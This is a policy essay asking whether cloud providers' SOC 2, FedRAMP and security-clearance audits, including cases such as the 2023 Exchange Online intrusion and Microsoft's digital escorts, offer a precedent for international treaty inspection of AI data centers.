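# Cloud Providers' Compliance Audits as a Precedent for Treaty Inspection of Data Centers

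## Cloud data centers, audits and treaty inspection

In cloud computing, a company called the provider rents out its computers over a network. It keeps them in large buildings called data centers, and its customers, called tenants, run their own programs on them remotely. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all American, lead the market. The industry calls them hyperscalers, and much of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence runs on their machines.

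Hyperscalers let many outsiders examine them. In a compliance audit, a private firm checks whether a company meets a stated standard, with the company's cooperation and within an agreed scope. Two of the best known are SOC 2, a private report on a company's security controls, and FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. Security agencies, foreign bank supervisors and export officials examine some of the same systems and sites for other purposes.

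Researchers worried about advanced AI have proposed a treaty that would limit how states may develop AI and let international inspectors enter data centers to check compliance. On the surface, these inspections resemble the audits that cloud providers already undergo. No AI treaty with inspection rights exists. It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' experience with auditors would make one easier to accept, and this depends partly on what an inspector would find inside a data center.

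### Inside a large data center

From outside, a large data center is a fenced site with guarded gates, cameras, a heavy electrical connection and a lot of cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, name the cooling equipment as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing capacity. A foreign government can therefore use satellites to learn, without anyone's permission, that a large site exists and roughly how big it is, but not what its machines are doing.

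The halls past the gates are big rooms with long rows of racks. A rack is a steel cabinet holding a stack of servers, and a server built for AI contains several accelerators, chips specialized for training and running AI models. A data center for advanced AI houses tens of thousands of accelerators, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Each accelerator can carry a serial number, so a person can walk down the row and check the accelerators against a list.

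In the data center halls, very fast links connect the accelerators to one another so that thousands of them can work on a single training run. A separate uplink connects the machines to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic at the uplink, which it treats as a chokepoint between the hardware and the party whose conduct is in question.

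Management software running on the hardware assigns machines to tenants, keeps their work separate and meters their use for billing. The workload is whatever a tenant runs on those machines, such as a web shop, a weather forecast or several months of training for a new AI model.

In an ordinary rental, the provider controls everything up to and including the management software. Its staff guard the site and replace broken chips, and tenants generally do not enter the data hall. The tenant controls the code, the data and the trained model. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data on hardware use to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation the job has used. It could not confirm what data went into the training, or whether the tenant ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the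 tenant's code and data. Even the findings about training and computation may be unreliable, since Heim and colleagues list evasion by tenants among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

An inspector who wants to count accelerators needs only the provider's cooperation, but one who wants to read training code also needs the tenant's, because the provider may not have the code. This distinction disappears when the provider and developer are the same company, as when Google trains its models in its own data centers. It is less clear in close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft or Anthropic's with AWS and Google Cloud.

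### What treaty inspectors would do there

In a treaty inspection, inspectors acting under an international agreement examine a site to check whether a state is keeping its obligations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors.

The inspectors' simplest task would be counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which states would register every sizable cluster of AI chips, with serial numbers where available, and inspectors could compare the machines with the register. Inspectors would also check for banned training runs. The draft prohibits training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in August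 2025.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection of data centers is deployable now, and its main drawback is the labor it takes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that providers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop anyone from moving chips in or out unnoticed, if both sides could monitor them jointly. It adds that inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside the data halls.

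Checking workloads is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would intercept data passing between chips, or measure the power the chips draw, to help show whether the results match what the operator declared. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Inspectors would also need assurance that a state has no undeclared computing elsewhere, which inspecting known data centers could not provide on its own.

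All of this concerns whether inspection would work. Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis. The hyperscalers' record with outside examiners might provide some evidence about those frictions.

### Two theses

Companies that are used to auditors may be willing to accept treaty inspectors. They already employ people who escort visitors, keep inventories and hand over logs, and their lawyers know how to write confidentiality terms, so a treaty inspection might resemble the audits they already host. Other industries operate under far closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. But in both industries the inspectors work for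 the company's own government. The examples therefore show that companies can operate under close inspection, but they don't show that companies would accept inspectors from a foreign government or an international body.

The opposing view, the intrusion thesis, is that foreign treaty inspectors differ so much from auditors that being used to audits does not make inspection easier to accept. The inspectors would act for a group of states that might include a rival. They would be looking for cheating, while auditors look for gaps in a security program, and what they learned along the way could be useful to a competitor or an army. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly warns that some actors may see verification as a danger to the security of their systems or as overly intrusive governance of their domestic affairs. The board adds that even basic facts,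 such as the location and amount of computing capacity, could reveal strategically sensitive information.

One precedent counts against the idea that companies used to audits will more readily accept treaty inspection. American drug makers had decades of experience with inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that in the 1990s they still lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, because they feared losing trade secrets. This is only one industry in one decade, so it settles little.

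The disagreement is about why companies object to scrutiny. If they mostly object to the disruption, the expense and the fear of leaks, their resistance should weaken with each audit that ends without a leak. If they object to whom the examiner works for, then even many uneventful audits by firms they chose themselves tell us very little about whether they would accept treaty inspection. The most informative cases fall between those audits and treaty inspection, where a hyperscaler has let in an examiner it did not choose or one who answers to a foreign government.

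### Company willingness and state consent

Both theses are about companies, which do not sign treaties. A state that joined an AI treaty could oblige firms on its territory to admit inspectors. The United States did something like this for chemical weapons when Congress passed an act in 1998, after the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, to make American firms comply. A hyperscaler cannot consent to treaty inspections in place of a government that refuses them. It might invite foreign experts to tour a data center, but that would not give them the right to return unannounced.

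Companies' willingness still matters, because they lobby the governments that negotiate treaties, as the drug makers did. A company that resents inspectors can also make their visits slow and useless without refusing them.

By the autumn of 2026, some AI company leaders were more open to international oversight than the US government was. At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards for measuring what the most advanced AI systems can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center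 on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Altman and Amodei head AI developers that rent much of their computing, so their support does not commit the companies that own the data centers.

Some governments are keener than Washington on international oversight of AI. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A treaty would cover little of the frontier without the United States and China, and those two have taken only small steps together so far. They agreed that month on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part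 in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement gives either country a right to enter the other's data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

An inspection may also need the consent of two states, because the country where a data center stands has jurisdiction over its territory, and the country where the operator has its headquarters has jurisdiction over the company. This overlap is common. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for computing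 capacity. These figures are estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. A host government might therefore agree to the inspection of a data center that Microsoft runs while the US government objected, or the reverse.

The consent of a few states would not be enough either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that AI developers can avoid some kinds of verification by renting data center capacity in other jurisdictions. A treaty between the United States and China would also send inspectors to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Tencent, and American companies' audit practices are not evidence of whether Chinese companies would accept inspection.

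### Six questions for comparing forms of scrutiny

The words "audit" and "inspection" are poor guides to how intrusive a visit is. Some audits go deeper than some inspections. Six questions allow a fairer comparison between any two forms of scrutiny:

1. Who sends the examiner? It may be customers who want reassurance, the company's own government, a foreign regulator or an organization of states.
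2. Who chooses and pays the examiner? A firm that the company hires would usually like the company to hire it again. An inspector on an international payroll has no such motive, though the state under inspection may have a say in who comes.
3. What does the examiner have to find out? Confirming that locks and logs work as the company described them is one job. Confirming that a government is not concealing a training run is another, and the host may be doing its best to make the examiner fail.
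4. How much may the examiner see? This can range from a folder of documents, through an escorted walk along the racks, to a tenant's code.
5. Who receives the findings? An unflattering report does less harm in the hands of customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement than in those of a rival government.
6. What does refusal cost? A company that turns an auditor away may lose sales, and one that turns a regulator away may lose a license. Under a treaty the refusal could itself count as a sign of cheating. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for that presumption.

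The two theses differ on what companies care about. If the familiarity thesis is right, resistance should rise mainly with how much the examiner may see, since that access causes the disruption and the risk of leaks. If the intrusion thesis is right, a hyperscaler should tolerate quite deep access by an examiner it trusts but resist shallow access by one who reports to a foreign state.

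## Independent security audits: SOC 2 and FedRAMP

In a compliance audit, an organization gives the examiner a written description of its controls, which are the measures it takes to meet the standard. A control might be a locked door, a log of who opened which file, or a rule that two engineers must approve every change to the software. The examiner tests whether the controls exist and work, then reports the result.

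The auditor relies on the audited organization at almost every step, because its staff write the system description, fetch the records and explain how the systems work. The auditor can challenge their answers but has no legal power to search, and cannot inspect rooms outside the agreed scope.

SOC 2 and FedRAMP both work this way. The main difference is that a company chooses its own controls under SOC 2, while the US government has traditionally chosen them under FedRAMP.

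### SOC 2 and its shared report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) maintains SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2. In a SOC 2 examination, the company's management first describes the service, including its hardware, software, staff, procedures and data, and the controls that protect them. An accounting firm then judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls are adequate. The AICPA (2022) publishes separate criteria for each judgment.

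A SOC 2 audit evaluates a company's controls against the trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security means protection against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*, while processing integrity means the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides which other categories to add. AWS's *SOC* page lists a report on every category except processing integrity.

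A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. AWS's fall 2025 reports cover 185 services over the twelve months to September 30, 2025, according to AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*.

Auditors can't check every event in a year, so they take samples. Suppose a manager must approve each visit to a data hall, and there were 5,000 visits. The auditor might pick 25 at random and look for the approvals. If 10% of the visits lacked approval, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 22%. If only one visit lacked approval, it would be 0.5%, assuming the visit was logged at all. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent lapses, but it is unlikely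 to catch a single event that somebody has tried to hide.

The auditor ends with an opinion. A clean opinion means the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. The auditor can also qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give one. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that the result is an examination report, not a certificate. Readers have to check the scope, tests and exceptions themselves.

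A hyperscaler can give the same audit report to thousands of customers. AWS customers download it from an online portal, and they and their auditors use it instead of visiting the data centers. An older post on the AWS security blog names Ernst & Young as the auditor and dates the first such reports to 2009. AWS also publishes a shorter version, SOC 3, for the general public.

Hyperscalers have long experience with auditors, but they pay for SOC 2 audits partly to keep other visitors out of their data centers. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that familiarity with audits would make treaty inspection easier to accept.

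### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, began in 2011. Before then, each federal agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. FedRAMP lets a provider go through one review that every agency can reuse. A provider that does not participate has little chance of selling cloud services to the federal government.

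The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. FedRAMP selects a set of them, called a baseline, for each level of harm that a breach could cause. The baselines from 2023 contain 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. The controls cover areas such as backups, staff screening, fire protection and visitor records.

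The traditional review runs on four documents, which FedRAMP's *Rev 5 baselines have been approved and released* (2023) lists:

1. In the system security plan, the provider explains how it meets each control.
2. In the security assessment plan, an independent assessor sets out what to test and how. The assessor is a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes and the provider hires. US export rules have also drawn on these firms.
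3. In the security assessment report, the assessor gives the results of interviews, technical tests and attempts to break in.
4. In the plan of action and milestones, the provider lists its open weaknesses and when it will fix them.

An official at a federal agency then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorization to operate. Other agencies can reuse the documents, but each still makes its own decision.

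A provider can therefore pass an audit with known weaknesses. A buyer can reasonably accept some risk in return for a useful service. That risk would be harder to accept in a treaty that bans certain training runs, because a single banned run would violate it.

After approval, the provider enters continuous monitoring, in which it keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting to its agency customers, and an assessor returns every year. FedRAMP itself criticized the old system as little more than periodic scans, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP also describes approval under the old process as a point-in-time assessment that rests mainly on filed paperwork.

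### The 2026 rules

In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced its scattered guidance with a single set of rules. It now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" because people confused that approval with an agency's authorization to operate. The firms once called third-party assessment organizations are now called independent assessors.

FedRAMP has two types of certification. The older type, Rev5, uses the NIST baselines. The newer type, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which describe results the provider has to achieve, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says the program will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* predicts that Rev5 status will end altogether by the close of 2028.

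Four classes replace FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High labels. For each class, the table shows Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison with the old levels, the uses for which FedRAMP presumes the class adequate, and the automated checks that the FedRAMP (2026) certification rules set for 20x.

| Class | Nearest old level | Presumed adequate for | Automated checks per indicator (20x) |
|---|---|---|---|
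| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses | Optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | At least one, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | At least two, required |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | At least four, required |

FedRAMP states that these classes measure only how much assurance a provider supplies, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as levels of security. A very secure service might hold only Class B because its owner doesn't want to pay for more reporting. For Class A, a provider can start from a SOC 2 Type 2 report completed within the past year, but it must also address some FedRAMP rules.

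FedRAMP adds that Class C and D providers typically give agencies information they would never share with private customers. This is good evidence that hyperscalers will disclose more to an examiner who matters to them. But federal agencies spend billions of dollars on cloud services, and a treaty inspectorate would lack that leverage because it would buy none.

FedRAMP has also changed the assessor's job. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to check that each measure matches its description and produces the intended result. They must examine the measures technically, reading the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents and screenshots alone. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when FedRAMP runs the review, the assessor no longer writes a separate plan and report or recommends whether to certify. The findings go into a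 record that the provider maintains, and the assessor checks that the provider has not improperly altered them. Agencies that sponsor a Rev5 certification can still ask for the traditional documents.

Providers must also supply much of their evidence in JSON, a structured text format that lets an agency's software process the evidence without anyone retyping it. This makes checking faster, but the provider's own systems still produce most of the data.

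Under the new system of collaborative continuous monitoring, a provider reports to its agency customers every three months. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the report to cover past and planned changes, security incidents and, above Class A, weaknesses that the provider has decided to accept. Class C and D providers must also hold a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask questions. The dates depend on the type of certification:

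- **20x:** The rules have applied to new applicants since July 4, 2026. They apply to existing holders from January 1, 2027, with a grace period that ends when the first independent assessment after that date begins.
- **Rev5:** The rules apply to new applicants from January 1, 2027, and to existing holders from April 2, 2027. The grace period ends on October 1, 2027.

Providers must report serious incidents without waiting for the quarterly report. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a Class D provider may have only 15 minutes to send its first notice.

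### What an assessor sees in a data center

The physical controls show roughly what an assessor would look at on site. The Rev5 list for Class B includes controls for entry permissions, doors, visitor records, emergency lighting, fire protection, temperature and humidity, water damage, and equipment going in or out. Class C adds alarms and surveillance equipment, cable protection, and backup power.

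To test these controls, an assessor could try a badge reader, watch the guards sign in a visitor, or compare the visitor log with the list of approvals. FedRAMP tells assessors to observe live processes and inspect the technical setup, but it allows sampling where a full review is impossible or would add little. An assessor therefore does not have to walk through every hall of every building.

Both lists also require an inventory of system components, which is the closest these audits come to counting chips. An assessor could check that a server listed in the inventory is in its rack, or that a server in the rack is listed in the inventory. A treaty inspector would do much the same with accelerators, using their serial numbers. However, the FedRAMP inventory exists so that the provider knows what it has to protect, and it covers only the service under review. A hall where a company trains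 its own AI models and handles no government data would normally be out of scope.

Assessors do not look at what tenants compute. Nothing in the Class B or Class C list requires the provider to find out whether a customer is running a payroll system or training an AI model. Several controls are meant to keep such information private, including encryption of stored data and isolation between programs that share a machine. If an assessor could easily open a tenant's files, that would be a finding against the provider.

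An assessor could therefore spend a week in a data center, confirm that every lock and log works, and leave without knowing that a banned training run was under way there. The audit still serves its customers, who want to know that their data is safe, and most of whom would object if the auditor read it. But years of successful audits show only that hyperscalers accept checks on their own security, and are very little evidence of whether the companies or their tenants would accept checks on workloads.

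### Disputed SOC 2 reports

The accounting profession has become worried about the uneven quality of SOC 2 reports. In 2026 the AICPA warned the accountants who review other firms' work that some firms' SOC 2 engagements had identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, this happens partly because some firms rely too heavily on software platforms that prepare the audit evidence. When reviewers see warning signs, they may now compare about five of a firm's reports, because a copied report can look fine on its own.

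The best-known dispute concerns Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. An anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied fabricated evidence and relied on auditors who rubber-stamped reports. Delve disputed this, saying that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used, according to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS. IANS told Delve's customers to treat a control as unproven if the auditor had written the conclusion before finishing the tests.

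The allegations are still disputed and don't involve the hyperscalers, but they show why a reader can learn so little from the name of the standard. Two companies can both advertise a SOC 2 report even if one's auditor tested the controls for months and the other's barely looked at them.

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Even a careful audit can miss a serious weakness if the standard doesn't cover it. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials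 and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, an identity system issues a token, which works like a digital pass. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service accepts tokens with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

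Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. After a large outage that year, it also stopped replacing such keys by hand, without having an automatic system ready. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had stolen the key.

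The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The news organization ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorized the government version of the service that the hackers entered. The board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, but it did not accuse the assessors of missing a broken control. The control lists do include key management, so a checklist can cover a topic without setting a requirement strict enough to stop an attack like this one.

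Other providers had gone further without being required to. The board said Google recorded many of its tokens in a database so that it could recognize one it had never issued. AWS used signing keys that worked only for a narrow action. A customer who only checked that each provider had federal approval would have missed these differences.

The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older approvals and hold special reviews of the most important services. It also wanted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check each year which practices the major providers had adopted and to publish the names of companies that refused to answer.

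The board's own investigation is relevant to treaty inspection because it was more intrusive than a normal audit and ended in a damning public report. Microsoft participated voluntarily, giving briefings and written answers, and the board thanked it for its full cooperation. However, the company cited legal privilege and declined to describe its deliberations over correcting an inaccurate blog post. So a hyperscaler will sometimes cooperate with an examiner it did not choose and whose findings it cannot keep private, but this examiner belonged to Microsoft's own government, which was also a major customer and a victim of the breach.

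### The dispute over GCC High

Microsoft had much more trouble satisfying FedRAMP's reviewers about Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of cloud services for sensitive government information. ProPublica reconstructed the dispute from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved through GCC High and where encryption protected it. Microsoft said the request was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone, but they never got the detail they wanted. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and FedRAMP told Microsoft it would have to start again.

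A new team resumed the review in 2024 and examined two of the many services in the package. It reported that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Several agencies already depended on the product, and the reviewers thought refusing it would cause too much disruption.

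Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided comprehensive documentation, and John Bergin, a former Army official who led the talks for Microsoft, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that they struggled to get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

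This case fits neither thesis well. The familiarity thesis predicts that a company with years of FedRAMP experience would answer such questions easily, and the intrusion thesis predicts less resistance to an examiner from the company's own government, especially with so much business at stake. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, so the problem may have been particular to Microsoft. People who had worked on Microsoft's systems told ProPublica that the company's own engineers found the old code hard to map.

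A company may give incomplete answers because it is hiding something, or because nobody there fully understands a system that grew over decades. FedRAMP could approve the service with a warning and leave each agency to decide, but treaty inspectors who received the same answers would have to tell their governments whether they suspected cheating.

The review also missed Microsoft's use of engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, which was a much simpler matter than encryption. The Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting, according to a department employee. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020 but acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice in government systems.

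Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately". Microsoft said it had shown Kratos how escorts supervised the engineers, but Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that some of those engineers might be foreign. The Justice Department's rule governed who could access the system, but an assessor working from the written plan would have found no mention of engineers in China.

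## Government security clearances and classified cloud regions

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret when its release could harm national security, and private contractors must meet much stricter rules to handle it. The National Industrial Security Program sets these rules. They became a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, in February 2021, according to *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide on a job board for people with clearances. Government inspectors can look further into a cleared company than a SOC 2 auditor or a FedRAMP assessor can.

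### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which can't apply for a clearance itself and must need the access for government work.

The federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) lists the other main conditions. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must hold personal clearances, and the last two must also be US citizens.

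Even at a company with a facility clearance, each employee who will see classified information needs a personal clearance, which requires a background investigation. In fiscal year 2026, an investigation costs $735 for a Secret clearance and $6,240 for Top Secret, according to *NISPOM in 2026*. Directors who don't need access can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them, so some directors may not be allowed to know about parts of their company's work.

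The company needs a further approval before it can store classified material on its own premises. If it later proves unable or unwilling to protect the material, the government can revoke the clearance. A milder penalty is to invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from bidding on new classified contracts.

### What government reviewers can examine

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects cleared contractors on behalf of the Defense Department. The government decides how often to review a company and how much to cover. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Under the eCFR rules, a review can cover employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". Reviewers can look inside containers not approved for classified material if a company representative is present. The company must also arrange private interviews with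 its staff and hand over relevant personnel and security records on request.

Between reviews, the company inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result to the government. It must report unfavorable information about cleared employees, as well as any attempt to gain unauthorized access. Under the same rules, a cleared employee escorting a foreign inspector during a treaty inspection would have to report questions that seemed designed to draw out classified information.

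Contractors accept this scrutiny, the deepest described so far, because they would lose their classified work if they refused. Their acceptance shows that a company can keep operating under unannounced visits and open access to its facilities. But these reviewers work for the company's own government and come to protect its secrets, while a treaty inspector would come to find out whether that government was hiding something.

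### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The government also asks whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the eCFR's test, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Officials consider any record of espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information, foreign government ownership, and security agreements between the countries involved.

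The remedy depends on how much influence the foreign interest has:

- **A small shareholder:** If it cannot put anyone on the board, the board may only need to pass a resolution certifying that the shareholder will have no access to classified information.
- **A controlling owner:** A special security agreement lets the owner keep a voice on the board but denies it a majority and unauthorized access. A stricter option is to give the owner's votes to cleared US citizens whom the government approves.
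- **Influence without ownership:** The company may have to change a loan or contract, or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business.

AWS, Microsoft and Google are American-owned, so foreign ownership is unlikely to be their main problem. But a treaty inspectorate with rights over their data centers might count as a foreign influence, depending on what those rights are. The right to enter a hall and count chips does not look like power over management, but the right to stop a training run or switch off machines comes closer, especially if the same machines serve a classified contract.

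The officials who apply this test work for the government that would have joined the treaty, so Congress could settle the question in the law implementing the treaty. Without such a law, a company that invited foreign inspectors would have to persuade those officials itself.

### Impact levels and classified regions

The Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels by how sensitive their information is. The table summarizes the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency. Virtual separation means software keeps tenants apart on shared machines, while physical separation means they use different machines.

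| Level | Information | Provider staff who may have access | Separation from other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or not very sensitive | People of any nationality | Can share a cloud with the general public |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified, including some support for military operations | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Strong virtual separation |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | Same as level 4 | Physical separation from tenants outside the federal government |
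| 6 | Classified up to Secret | US citizens only | Dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified information |

The guide is inconsistent about level 5, because another passage allows virtual separation there. The department has revised the guide since January 2025. A seventh release includes more questions for providers about their staff and who has access, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). "DoW" stands for Department of War, the Defense Department's newer name.

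DISA first gives a service a provisional authorization at a certain level, and then the military customer decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Even at level 6, the provider hires an independent assessor, of the kind FedRAMP uses, to test the department's extra controls.

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as a unit. Azure Government Secret, Microsoft's region for Secret work, has three locations more than 500 miles apart, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Cleared US citizens operate it. It connects to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, and IL6 rules forbid any other outside connection. The software that manages the machines must also run inside this closed environment, so engineers cannot administer the region from the public internet.

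AWS has run a region for Top Secret work since 2014 and one for Secret work since 2017. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud and can run in a building the customer chooses.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft had also been using engineers in China to work on Defense Department systems for nearly a decade when ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025. The work involved information at levels 4 and 5, which the department's rules barred foreign persons from accessing. To get around the rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts," US workers with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

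An engineer in China would open a request to fix a problem, and an escort in the United States would take it and meet the engineer in a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government cloud. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

The weakness was that many escorts couldn't understand what they were pasting. A job advertisement offered $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance but treated technical skills as a bonus. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would not notice if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He said the arrangement provided a recording and a witness, and he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said activity logs and other safeguards left minimal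 risk.

ProPublica did not identify any attack by the escorted engineers and noted that it was hard to know whether there had been one.

Cost was one reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for Microsoft, said that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to do the work, but that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government.

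Microsoft evidently did not think foreign nationality should keep its engineers away from sensitive military systems. The strongest objections came from the government after the practice became public. A company may be less concerned about foreigners' access than its government is, at least when the foreigners are its own employees and save it money. This fits neither thesis well, since both are about what companies will resist.

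### The security plan and the new rules

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts in its security plan. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. Several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access to the government cloud. The plan did not mention that these people could be foreign citizens working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts.

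DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said officials had failed to ask the perfect question. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the process only to Kratos, not directly to federal officials.

A treaty inspectorate could make the same mistake if it relied on written declarations. The description in Microsoft's plan was accurate but incomplete, so checking it against what happened on screen would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Someone had to ask who the unscreened people were and where they worked. An inspectorate would have to ask similarly specific questions about who was using a cluster and what they were using it for.

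The department then tightened its rules in stages. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. According to ProPublica, the department sent the company a letter of concern in August about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems.

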